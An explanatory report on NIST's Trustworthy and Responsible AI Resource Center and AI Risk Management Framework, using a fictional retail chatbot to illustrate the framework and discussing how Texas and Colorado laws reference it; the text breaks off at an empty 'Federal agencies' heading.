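# The NIST Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center (AIRC)

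## What the resource center is and where it came from

The NIST Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center (AIRC) is a public website that helps organisations manage the risks of the artificial intelligence they build or use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, opened it on 30 March 2023. Its central document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST had published two months earlier. Almost everything else on the site helps people apply that framework: a Playbook of suggested actions, a glossary, tables that match the framework to other standards, examples of its use, a catalogue of measurement methods and technical reports. All of it is free, and NIST cannot require anyone to follow it.

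### A measurement agency

Congress founded NIST in 1901, as the National Bureau of Standards, to give American science and trade reliable measurements. The agency still calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and works with industry on technical standards. It does not license AI products, inspect their makers or issue fines.

NIST's influence on computing has often come from running public tests. In the Text Retrieval Conference, which began in 1992, research groups run their search systems on the same documents and queries, and human assessors judge the results. In its face recognition tests, NIST runs developers' algorithms on photographs the developers have not seen and publishes the error rates. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a recent addition, the AI Technology Evaluation, which is to grade models in selected areas on data exclusive to the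 programme.

NIST described its AI work in terms of measurement before the framework existed. *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft that NIST circulated ahead of a workshop, puts research on metrics and measurement methods at the centre. That approach suits error rates better than it suits much of what worries people about AI. Elham Tabassi, who led the framework's development as chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, said in *AI Risk Management*, a discussion with the law firm Wiley, that privacy, interpretability, safety and bias involve human judgement and that no single number or threshold captures them. NIST could write a test for face recognition, but for these qualities it wrote a procedure that organisations can follow.

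### From the 2019 plan to version 1.0

In February 2019 an executive order instructed NIST to plan how federal agencies should take part in writing technical standards for AI, and NIST published the plan that August. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill.

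NIST had already published two similar frameworks, the Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 and the Privacy Framework in 2020. Both sort the outcomes an organisation should aim for into a few broad functions, then divide those into categories and subcategories. Each organisation can draw up a profile of the outcomes that matter most to it, and neither framework sets a pass mark. The AI RMF has the same structure, with four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

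NIST drafted the AI RMF over about eighteen months, according to its *AI RMF Development* (2021). It issued a request for information on 29 July 2021, held a first workshop on 19–21 October, and published a concept paper on 13 December. It then took comments on two drafts and discussed them at workshops on 29–31 March and 18–19 October 2022, before releasing version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

In a response to the request for information, UC Berkeley pointed out that NIST had promised help with the risks of "intended use cases" and warned that this focus could miss other foreseeable uses, including misuse. In version 1.0, NIST says organisations should anticipate, among other things, the risks of use beyond the intended purpose. Other commenters may have made the same point, so the change cannot be credited to Berkeley alone.

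NIST called the framework a living document and expected to hold a formal review, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House gave NIST the task of revising the framework. In August 2026, the web version of the framework's *Executive Summary* carried a notice that a revision was in progress.

### Voluntary guidance, AI actors and the lifecycle

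*NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classes the framework as non-binding and voluntary. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to bear and which of the framework's outcomes to pursue. Its firmest recommendation is that when a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risks.

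NIST addresses its guidance to "AI actors", the OECD's term for everyone who plays an active part in an AI system's life cycle. For a diagnostic tool in a hospital, they would include the firm that trained the model, the vendor that built it into a product, the hospital that bought it and the doctors who use it. NIST's 2021 concept paper named people who might suffer harm, such as patients, as a fourth audience and a key motive for the guidance. Version 1.0 places them, together with advocacy groups and researchers, in a separate audience that informs the main one.

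The lifecycle is the sequence in which these actors do their work: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building the model, verifying and validating it, deploying it, and operating and monitoring it. NIST adapted the scheme from the OECD and gave more weight to test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) at every stage. It also recommends, as best practice, that the people who check a model not be the ones who built it.

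The stages matter because no single actor sees all the risk. The firm that trained the hospital's model may not know which patients the hospital will use it on, and the hospital may not know how the firm measured the model's errors.

### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, borrowing several of the definitions from international standards:

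- Valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and goes on doing so without failure for a given time under given conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it keeps out unauthorised access and use, and it withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully.
- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and identifiable actors answer for the results.
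- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what that output means in its context.
- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects human autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting observation and giving people control over their data.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the actors responsible deal with discrimination and harmful bias, whether it comes from institutions, from data and algorithms, or from human thinking.

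Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics, since privacy and good explanations don't make a system trustworthy if it doesn't work. The characteristics can also conflict. Suppose a hospital wants to predict complications of a rare disease and has the records of only 200 patients. Adding random noise to the data protects patients by making each one harder to identify. But with so few records, the noise also hides part of the pattern that the model has to learn. Predictions therefore become less accurate, probably most of all for the smallest groups of patients, which may also make them less fair.

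NIST describes this conflict in general terms and offers no formula for resolving it. Analysis can show that a tradeoff exists and how large it is, but NIST says that the choice depends on the values relevant in that setting, and that the organisation should make it openly and be able to justify it.

### The launch and what the site holds

NIST announced the resource center in the week of the White House's Summit for Democracy and released the first complete version of the Playbook with it. In its launch bulletin, NIST called the site a "one-stop-shop" for foundational content, technical documents and toolkits. ANSI (2023), the private body that coordinates American standards work, described the site as a repository for current federal guidance on AI. *NIST Debuts Trustworthy and Responsible AI Resource Center*, published in Nextgov/FCW, noted that this guidance came when there was no overarching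 federal law.

NIST already had a web page for the framework. Reva Schwartz, a research scientist on the NIST team that wrote the framework and the Playbook, said in FedTech's *NIST’s Newest Research Center Helping Agencies Understand AI Risks* (2023) that the AIRC, unlike that page, was meant to be a community effort. As an example, she said that NIST had issued the Playbook as a spreadsheet and then made a 210-page PDF after several users asked for one.

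The glossary had more than 800 terms by September 2023. Schwartz justified it by saying that most thinking about AI concerns performance, while trustworthiness has its own vocabulary that practitioners may not know.

The use cases are accounts of organisations applying the framework, grouped under government, industry and academia. They are narrower in scope than profiles. In a set of workshop slides, NIST gave one bank's use of face recognition to sign up customers as an example of a use case, and guidance for financial lending in general as an example of a profile. NIST states on its *Use Cases* page that it does not validate or endorse any organisation's approach, so the accounts show what organisations report doing but do not establish that it worked.

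The technical reports each cover a single subject in more depth. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, with Schwartz as lead author, covers bias; *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* covers explainability; and a draft of version 1.2 of NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* covers secure software development. In September 2026 the NIST home page also featured the report on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation that combined data from human testers with the judgements of expert annotators. Newer work deals with AI agents. In November NIST (2026) released for comment a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and possible defences. The draft was released under the label "Super Intelligence", which US agencies now use for AI.

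### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches parts of the framework to parts of another standard, law or set of principles. A company that already works to an international standard can use one to see which of its existing processes bear on which NIST outcomes. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* has a dozen entries, from NIST itself, standards bodies, Microsoft, a software trade association, UC Berkeley and institutions in Japan, Korea and Singapore. This is a row from Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems:

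| AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Govern 2.2: staff and partners receive training in AI risk management, so that they can do their duties in line with policies, procedures and agreements | 7.2 Competence |

Both entries concern staff competence, but their provisions differ. Clause 7.2 requires an organisation to work out what competence its people need, make sure they have it, and keep documents as evidence. A firm that gave everyone a training course but kept no records could reasonably claim to have achieved Govern 2.2, yet an auditor could still fail it on clause 7.2. Matching topics therefore do not prove compliance, and NIST warns on its list that a crosswalk does not imply that either document fully covers the other.

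The tables NIST hosts also vary in detail. An August 2025 crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk management, matches the whole of Govern to clauses on leadership, integration and design. The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, matches individual categories, pairing Govern 2, on accountability, with clauses on allocating responsibilities and on approval. Microsoft's table goes down to single subcategories, but Microsoft made it from the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and the NIST copy contains minor errors. For example, entry B.2.2 of the standard appears as "AI policy" in one row and as "Customers" in another.

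Another problem is that NIST's own comparison of the seven characteristics with the OECD principles and the EU AI Act dates from January 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. Anyone who has to comply with the version adopted in 2024 needs to consult its text.

### What NIST promised and what exists

According to the launch bulletin, the AIRC included a tracker of AI standards around the world and a metrics hub for testing, but these features were almost certainly not on the site yet. NIST's *About the Center* lists a standards hub and a metrics hub among enhancements expected "in the coming months". Nextgov/FCW's reporter found the same wording at the launch, and FedTech still described the metrics hub as coming soon in September 2023.

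The About page is also out of date. In July 2026 it still listed a metrics hub as planned for the coming months, although the site's menu, visible on NIST's *Appendices* page, already listed an AI Metrology Center. The table compares the 2023 promises with what the site offered in the second half of 2026.

| Feature | Promise in 2023 | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards tracker | A hub connecting standards from around the world | No entry in the site's menu |
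| Metrics hub | Help with testing and evaluation | Open, as the Metrology Center |
| Final glossary | A final version to replace the test spreadsheet, after public input | A glossary in the menu, with no label marking it as final |
| Views by role | Content tailored to each visitor's role and expertise | Playbook filters by role since the launch; site-wide tailoring still a plan on the About page |
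| Contributed case studies | Material from outside organisations | A use-case page, open to submissions |

The Metrology Center is the most substantial part of the AIRC that NIST has delivered. In November 2026, each entry on its page gave a metric or method with a short definition, the characteristics and lifecycle stages it applies to, and references. Cohen's kappa, for example, measures how far two people who label the same data agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 80% of items and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. Other entries cover language model benchmarks and ways to test whether an AI agent misuses the tools it can access.

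Anyone with a free GitHub account can propose an entry, and the review is public. NIST does not vouch for the suitability of anything in the catalogue. A hospital could use the catalogue to find a fairness metric, but would have to judge whether the metric fits its patients.

The AI RMF Roadmap, which NIST published alongside version 1.0, lists work still to do. Inside Cybersecurity's *NIST’s ‘roadmap’ for AI risk management framework foresees extensive industry engagement* counted ten areas for collaboration, including methods for setting risk tolerances, more testing and evaluation, guidance on explainability, and the human side of working with AI. NIST did not commit outright to any of them. It wrote in the Roadmap that outside organisations might do the work on their own, and that its own part would depend partly on resources.

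Progress is easiest to see on alignment with international standards, which NIST (2023) called a top priority. The crosswalks support this alignment, as does a plan for global engagement on AI standards that the AIRC hosts. The Roadmap also calls for measuring whether the framework works, which is harder. In version 1.0, NIST said it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness with the AI community, including ways to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy, and share the results broadly. None of the three reports featured on the AIRC's home page in September 2026 was such an evaluation.

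## The framework, Playbook and Generative AI Profile applied to a chatbot

The working part of the AI RMF is the Core, the full list of outcomes under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each outcome is a numbered subcategory: Govern 1.6, for example, is that an organisation has a way of keeping an inventory of its AI systems. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) contains 19 categories and 72 subcategories:

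| Function | What it covers | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities and culture | 6 | 19 |
| Map | The system's context, and whom it could help or harm | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Testing the system and tracking its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Deciding what to do about the risks, and responding to failures | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, and its policies affect the other three functions. For instance, a rule about who may approve a launch affects what testers must record and who reads their results. NIST expects most organisations to begin with Govern and then move to Map. After that, they can work in any order, return to earlier steps, and leave out subcategories they lack the capacity for.

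### One chatbot through the four functions

Suppose a retailer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders, returns and products. It buys access to another company's language model and builds the bot on it. The retailer and all its numbers are fictional.

Under Govern, the retailer makes its head of customer service responsible for the bot and sets a risk tolerance of at most 2% wrong answers. Documenting that tolerance falls under Map 1.5 of the Core, while Govern 1.3 covers using it to decide how much risk management the bot needs. Under Govern 6.2, the retailer also plans what its staff will do if the supplier's model fails.

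Under Map, the retailer records who will use the bot, in what circumstances, and what could go wrong. Some customers will be in a hurry or writing in a second language. The bot might promise a refund the retailer doesn't give, or tell someone with a nut allergy that a snack is safe. The retailer estimates how likely and how serious each possible harm is (Map 5.1). This is harder with a bought-in model. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that a developer may measure risk differently from the organisation that deploys its system. By the end of Map, the retailer should know enough to decide initially whether to build the bot.

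Under Measure, the retailer asks the bot 1,000 questions that customers have asked before. Employees who did not build the bot grade the answers, in line with Measure 1.3. They find 40 wrong answers, or 4%, which is twice the tolerance.

Under Manage, the retailer has to respond to the risk, and Manage 1.3 lists four options: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Accepting the risk would mean abandoning the 2% limit. Transferring it, for example through insurance or a contract with the supplier, could cover the retailer's losses, but customers would still get the wrong answers. Avoiding it would mean not launching. The retailer chooses to mitigate the risk by limiting the bot to approved documents. When a customer asks a question, software searches the retailer's current policies and product pages and gives the relevant passages to the model. It instructs the model to answer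 only from those passages, and to pass the customer to a person if they don't contain the answer.

The retailer then tests the bot on 1,000 new questions and finds 12 wrong answers, or 1.2%. After launch, staff check a sample of conversations every week, customers can report mistakes, and a named manager can switch the bot off.

The second result, 12 errors in 1,000 questions, does not rule out a true error rate slightly above the tolerance. NIST says in the Core that performance assessments should include measures of uncertainty, and at the usual 95% confidence level, the range for this result is about 0.7% to 2.1%. If the retailer had found 24 errors in 2,000 questions, the error rate would have been the same, but the range would have been about 0.8% to 1.8%, all of it below the tolerance.

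An error rate also gives every mistake the same weight, although NIST defines risk by severity as well as likelihood. If one of the 12 wrong answers was about nuts and the other 11 were about opening hours, the one about nuts probably matters more than the rest together. Even a rate of 1.2% means about 120 wrong answers a month if 10,000 customers each ask one question in that time. Under Manage 1.4, the retailer should document this remaining risk.

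### What the Playbook adds

The Core covers Manage 1.3 in two sentences, while the Playbook spends a page on it, with an explanation, suggested actions, questions to answer in writing, and references. NIST describes the Playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (2023), by the American advocacy group the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists 102 actions from the Playbook's Govern material alone.

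The explanation of Manage 1.3 in NIST's *Manage* connects the decision to earlier work. An organisation should use what it learned under Govern 1, Map 5 and Measure 2, and judge each risk against the tolerance it has set. If a regulator or profession already has criteria for acceptable risk, the organisation can follow those. Otherwise it can base its plan on established practices, such as the model risk management that US bank regulators have published guidance on. Five suggested actions follow, which the retailer could carry out like this:

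| Suggested action | What the retailer could do |
|---|---|
| Observe existing legal, sector and professional standards when applying risk tolerances | Check what consumer law says about refunds and product information |
| Document procedures for acting on risks to trustworthiness | Write down that an error rate above 2% means taking the bot offline |
| Give priority to physical safety, legal liability, compliance, and harm to people or society | Fix answers about allergies first, refunds second and opening hours last |
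| Identify response plans, resources and teams | Name the people who keep the approved documents up to date |
| Store documentation securely, where the relevant people can reach it | Keep the test questions, the answers and the marks |

The documentation questions are whether anyone has reviewed the system for compliance with relevant laws, standards and guidance, how far the organisation has defined the regulations it works under, and whether it set up a risk management system for this deployment. Written answers would let a new manager or an outside auditor see why the retailer launched the bot.

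This guidance helps an organisation keep records more than it helps it choose how to respond to a risk. NIST does not say when to mitigate a risk and when to avoid it, and the order of priorities in the third action is the closest it comes to a decision rule. The references are also general. NIST lists the same seven for all four subcategories of Manage 1.

The entry for Manage 2.2, on keeping a deployed system useful, is more practical. It covers drift, which is change in a system's performance after launch. The retailer's bot could drift if the supplier updates the model or customers start asking about products that were not in the tests. NIST's suggestions include business rules that restrict what a system may output in certain contexts, and ways for users to report how changes affect them. One such rule could send every allergy question to a member of staff.

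NIST planned to update the Playbook about twice a year. It now says that it will do so after it has revised the framework.

### Profiles and the Generative AI Profile

The Core and the Playbook are general enough to cover a chatbot, a credit model or a robot. To adapt them, organisations write profiles, and NIST's *AI RMF Profiles* (2023) describes three kinds:

- A use-case profile applies the Core to a particular setting, such as hiring or fair housing.
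- A temporal profile records the state of risk management at one time. An organisation can write a Current Profile and a Target Profile, and the differences between them are the work it still has to do. The retailer's current profile might show that customers have no way to appeal against the bot's answers, and its target profile that they should have one.
- A cross-sectoral profile covers a technology or activity that many industries share, such as large language models, cloud services or procurement.

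NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so anyone can write one. Its own main example is the Generative AI Profile, a cross-sectoral profile published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for the profile.

A public working group advised NIST on the Generative AI Profile through an online workspace. The group limited itself to governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance, which means tracing where content came from and how it has changed. As a result, the Profile's suggested actions mainly address those four subjects, and they cover 49 of the Core's 72 subcategories. Provenance appears repeatedly, though it matters more for a faked photograph than for a chatbot's answer about a retailer's returns policy. Map 1.5, on documenting risk tolerances, has no suggested actions.

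The profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST suggests one way of grouping them, with data privacy in all three groups:

- Faults in the model or system: confabulation; dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias and homogenisation (outputs that are too alike); and poorly vetted or untraceable components from suppliers.
- Misuse and problems in how people use it: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; obscene or abusive content; misinformation and disinformation; cyberattacks; and unhealthy relations between people and AI, such as excessive trust.
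- Effects on society at large: environmental damage and breaches of intellectual property.

Confabulation, often called hallucination, is the retailer's main problem. A language model produces text by predicting likely next words from patterns in its training data. This process generates both true and false statements, and the false ones can sound just as confident. NIST adds that a model may also generate false reasoning or citations to support a wrong answer. Limiting the bot to approved documents therefore does not eliminate the risk, because it could still cite a real page for a rule that isn't on it.

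Each action in the profile has a code made up of the function, the subcategory and a running number. Three of them bear directly on the bot's false answers:

- MS-2.5-003, the third action under Measure 2.5, is to check the sources and citations in a system's outputs, both before launch and during monitoring. The retailer's staff would open the cited page and see whether it supports the answer.
- MG-3.1-003 is to assess a model's risks again after connecting it to a store of documents, and to do the same for any third-party model in a use that the initial tests did not cover. The retailer's second round of 1,000 questions did this.
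- MG-4.1-002 is to monitor the system after launch, particularly for confabulation, and to evaluate whether the monitoring works. The retailer could slip known errors into the weekly sample and count how many its checkers catch.

NIST also warns against relying on anecdotal tests or on exams designed for humans. For example, a supplier's claim that its model passed a professional licensing exam gives the retailer little evidence of how the chatbot will handle a customer's question about a late parcel.

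### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Neither the Playbook nor the Generative AI Profile gives an acceptable rate of wrong answers. In action GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests that an organisation set minimum performance thresholds and review them before approving a launch, but lets the organisation choose the thresholds. This is the main objection to the framework's design. If the retailer had accepted up to 5% wrong answers, the first version of the bot, with 40 wrong answers in 1,000, would have passed. The retailer could have named an owner, mapped the harms, run the same test and filed the same documents, and still launched a bot that gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

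NIST defends its position mainly on the grounds that the level of risk people will accept depends on the application, law, social norms, and the organisation's priorities and resources, and that it changes over time. NIST also argues that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive, because some failures will always occur and unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources. It tells organisations to follow their sector's rules where these exist and to define a "reasonable" risk tolerance where they don't.

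The argument from context is right that no single limit on errors would suit all systems. An error rate of 2% may be tolerable in a chatbot that answers questions about parcels, but it would be alarming in one that gives doses of medicine. A limit strict enough for medicine would keep many useful shopping chatbots off the market, and relaxing it to suit shops would make it dangerous in a hospital.

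Limits should vary between uses, but a regulator could set them instead of the organisation deploying the system. The retailer saves money when the bot replaces staff, while customers bear some of the harm from its mistakes, so the retailer has a reason to choose lenient limits. Banking shows how outsiders can supply at least some of the criteria. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, including in customer service. OCC (2026) includes illustrative risk tiers and sections on testing and independent challenge. A bank that deployed the same chatbot could therefore expect questions from outside examiners.

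The framework makes a lenient risk tolerance easier to find, because an organisation that follows it writes the figure down, has senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, and involves assessors who did not build the system. The framework does not require the organisation to show customers the figure. NIST concedes that using the AI RMF will not by itself provide the right incentives, and that a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings because nobody has worked out what level of risk to tolerate. EPIC wants legislators to address part of this problem by requiring the recommendations that the leading AI frameworks share.

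So the objection holds against anyone who treats use of the framework as proof that a system is good. A customer or business partner who hears that the retailer "follows the NIST framework" should ask what tolerance it set, when, and how the bot performed.

### Catastrophic risks and stopping development

The same problem is more serious when a failure could harm people far beyond an organisation's own customers. The framework advises organisations to stop work on a system with unacceptable risks, including when "catastrophic risks are present". But NIST does not define "catastrophic" or give a test for it in *Framing Risk*, so the organisation has to judge for itself. None of the 72 subcategories mentions catastrophic risk. The closest are Manage 1.1, on deciding whether development or deployment should go ahead, and Manage 2.4, on being able to switch off a system that doesn't behave as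 intended.

While the framework was being drafted, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, responded to NIST's 2021 request for information. The institute called evaluating long-term, improbable, systemic and high-impact effects one of the greatest challenges in managing AI risk, and asked NIST to address scenarios that could be catastrophic or even existential for society. NIST's concept paper that December used very similar language. It left out "existential" but mentioned the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", meaning that such systems act as people intend. In version 1.0, neither the chapter on risk nor the Core repeats that phrase. The executive summary says only that AI risks can be long- or short-term, probable or improbable, and high- or low-impact.

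Others made similar requests before version 1.0 came out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* pointed to AI that supports decisions in energy, transport and healthcare, where a cyberattack or malfunction could cause massive damage or loss of life. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offered guidance on events with very high or catastrophic consequences for whole societies. NIST's Playbook lists this paper among the references for Manage 2.2.

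The chatbot example shows why such events need separate treatment. Counting errors works when errors are fairly common and each does limited damage. If a model passes 1,000 tests without failure, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%. A retailer could accept that rate, but it would be far too high if one failure could kill thousands of people. An assessor would then need other evidence, such as what the model can do and how well the safeguards resist attack.

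The Generative AI Profile partly addresses this. NIST suggests that developers of highly capable models plan, before they start, how they will test for dangerous capabilities in CBRN weapons and cyberattacks (GV-1.3-003). It also suggests planning how to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). However, NIST limited the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence in 2024, and excluded speculative risks from more advanced future systems. On biological weapons, it cited research that found the language models of the time gave little more help than a search engine. This limit keeps the guidance based on solid evidence, but the guidance can fall behind when models improve quickly, and a developer that waits for evidence of a catastrophic risk may get it too late.

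UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) tried to fill the gap with its own profile for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can put to many different uses. This directs the guidance at the models' developers, who are best placed to act on it. The retailer can check what its bot says about returns, but it lacks the expertise and access to find out whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. Like NIST's profile, the CLTC profile is voluntary, so the developer still decides whether to use it and when to stop.

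*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, and would take part of that decision away from them. NIST would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and independent examiners would check that developers had the safeguards in place.

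## How laws, agencies and companies use the framework

NIST cannot make anyone follow the AI RMF, but legislatures can attach legal consequences to it. A Texas law now in force gives some companies that follow NIST's guidance a defence against penalties. Colorado passed a law that made the framework part of a legal duty, but repealed the law before it took effect.

### Texas: a defence for companies that find their own violations

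The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) bans a few uses of AI, including deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, or in a way that intentionally encourages suicide or crime. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. A court can then impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

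Under section 552.105(e)(2)(D), a company cannot be held liable for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk.

Suppose an employee of a letting agency sets its tenant-screening software to reject applicants of one religion, and the agency's annual review finds the setting. The agency has a defence if it substantially complies with the profile, but if it follows no framework, the review doesn't protect it. If the agency had instead learned of the setting from a complaint or a test, it would have a defence with or without a framework. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, lists feedback, testing, state guidelines and risk reviews together and then gives the condition about frameworks, but in the Act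 that condition applies only to internal reviews.

The advantage of following NIST is therefore narrow, especially since most of the bans depend on intent. For example, the retailer's chatbot from the previous section could repeatedly invent refunds without violating HB 149, although consumer law might still apply.

It is also odd that the Act names the profile for generative AI rather than the AI RMF itself, since tenant-screening software may not generate any text or images. The AI RMF presumably counts as another recognised framework. "Substantially complies" is harder to interpret, because the Act does not define it and NIST wrote the profile as a set of suggestions, with no minimum number to carry out.

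When the attorney general investigates a complaint, they can ask for the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations, and a description of monitoring and safeguards. A company that has worked through the framework's Measure and Manage functions should already have most of this on file.

Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists the Act as in force since 1 January 2026. The Act's future depends partly on federal law. In a statement attached to the signed bill, the Texas governor wrote that if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules, he would instruct agencies to do what was necessary to protect the state's federal funding.

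### Colorado: a duty that never took effect

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. High-risk systems were those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The Act referred to the AI RMF in two places.

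Section 6-1-1703(2)(a) required these companies to run a risk management programme that was reasonable given the company's size, the nature of its systems, the sensitivity and volume of its data, and the guidance in the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework of equivalent strictness. The AI RMF was thus a benchmark, and a small firm could have justified doing less than a large one. A company that met all its duties under the section gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove that the company had not taken such care.

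Section 6-1-1706(3) offered a defence to a company that discovered and cured a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. The company also had to otherwise comply with the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an alternative that was at least equivalent or that the attorney general had designated. Read literally, the defence required both documents, although either could have served as the benchmark for the programme. The company had to prove that it qualified.

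Colorado's original law never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* mentions neither NIST nor any risk framework, and instead gives companies specific tasks. Before using an automated tool that materially influences a decision about someone's job, loan or home, a company must tell the person. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language, and on request it must offer a human review where commercially reasonable. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes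 that the bill removes the duty of care, the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that businesses will still use governance frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. That may be right, but the new Act drops the duty of reasonable care, so evidence that a company followed the AI RMF would probably matter more in a negligence case than in a case under the Act.

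In late November 2026, Colorado's replacement for its AI Act was still due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the attorney general's rules impose no obligations until at least twelve months after their final publication. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

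| Law | Reference to NIST | What a company gains by following NIST | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | Most recent Generative AI Profile | A defence for violations found by internal review | In force |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Latest AI RMF | Support for a presumption of reasonable care, and part of a defence | Blocked, then repealed; never applied |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | Nothing specific | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

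### When a law cites the latest version

The Texas law and Colorado's first law both referred to whichever version of NIST's text is newest. Legislators therefore don't have to amend the law each time NIST updates its guidance, but NIST can change a state law's effect without a vote in that state. This is a practical problem because NIST is revising the AI RMF.

If the 2024 Colorado law had taken effect and NIST had then published version 2.0 of the AI RMF, a company whose programme matched version 1.0 would have had to justify it against the new text immediately, because the clause allowed no transition period. The new version could also have lowered the standard, because the defence required other frameworks, but not the AI RMF, to be at least equivalent to the Act's own requirements. If NIST had removed material on bias, a company could have relied on the new version in a discrimination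 case. The attorney general could designate additional frameworks, but the clause gave no power to remove the AI RMF from the list.

Texas has a different problem because its law cites the profile by its full title. A new version of the AI RMF would not affect that reference until NIST also revised the profile. If NIST withdrew the profile or reissued it under another name, a court might have to decide whether the successor counts. A new name is possible because federal agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Companies could instead rely on the law's clause about other recognised frameworks.

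Courts in some US states have also held it unconstitutional for a legislature to adopt another body's future changes to a standard in advance, because doing so hands over its power to make law. Courts sometimes avoid the problem by reading a reference to such a standard as meaning the version that existed when the law passed. The constitutional objection is weaker against the Texas law than it would be against one that ordered everyone to follow NIST's framework, because the Texas clause only offers a defence and accepts alternatives.

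Legislators could avoid these problems by citing a dated edition. Companies would know exactly what to follow, but the law would go out of date because AI guidance ages quickly. Legislators could also cite the latest version and let companies rely on the previous one for a year. Until a legislature does that, a company that wants the Texas defence would be wise to keep a dated copy of the version it followed and a record of when it reviewed any new one.

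### Federal agencies

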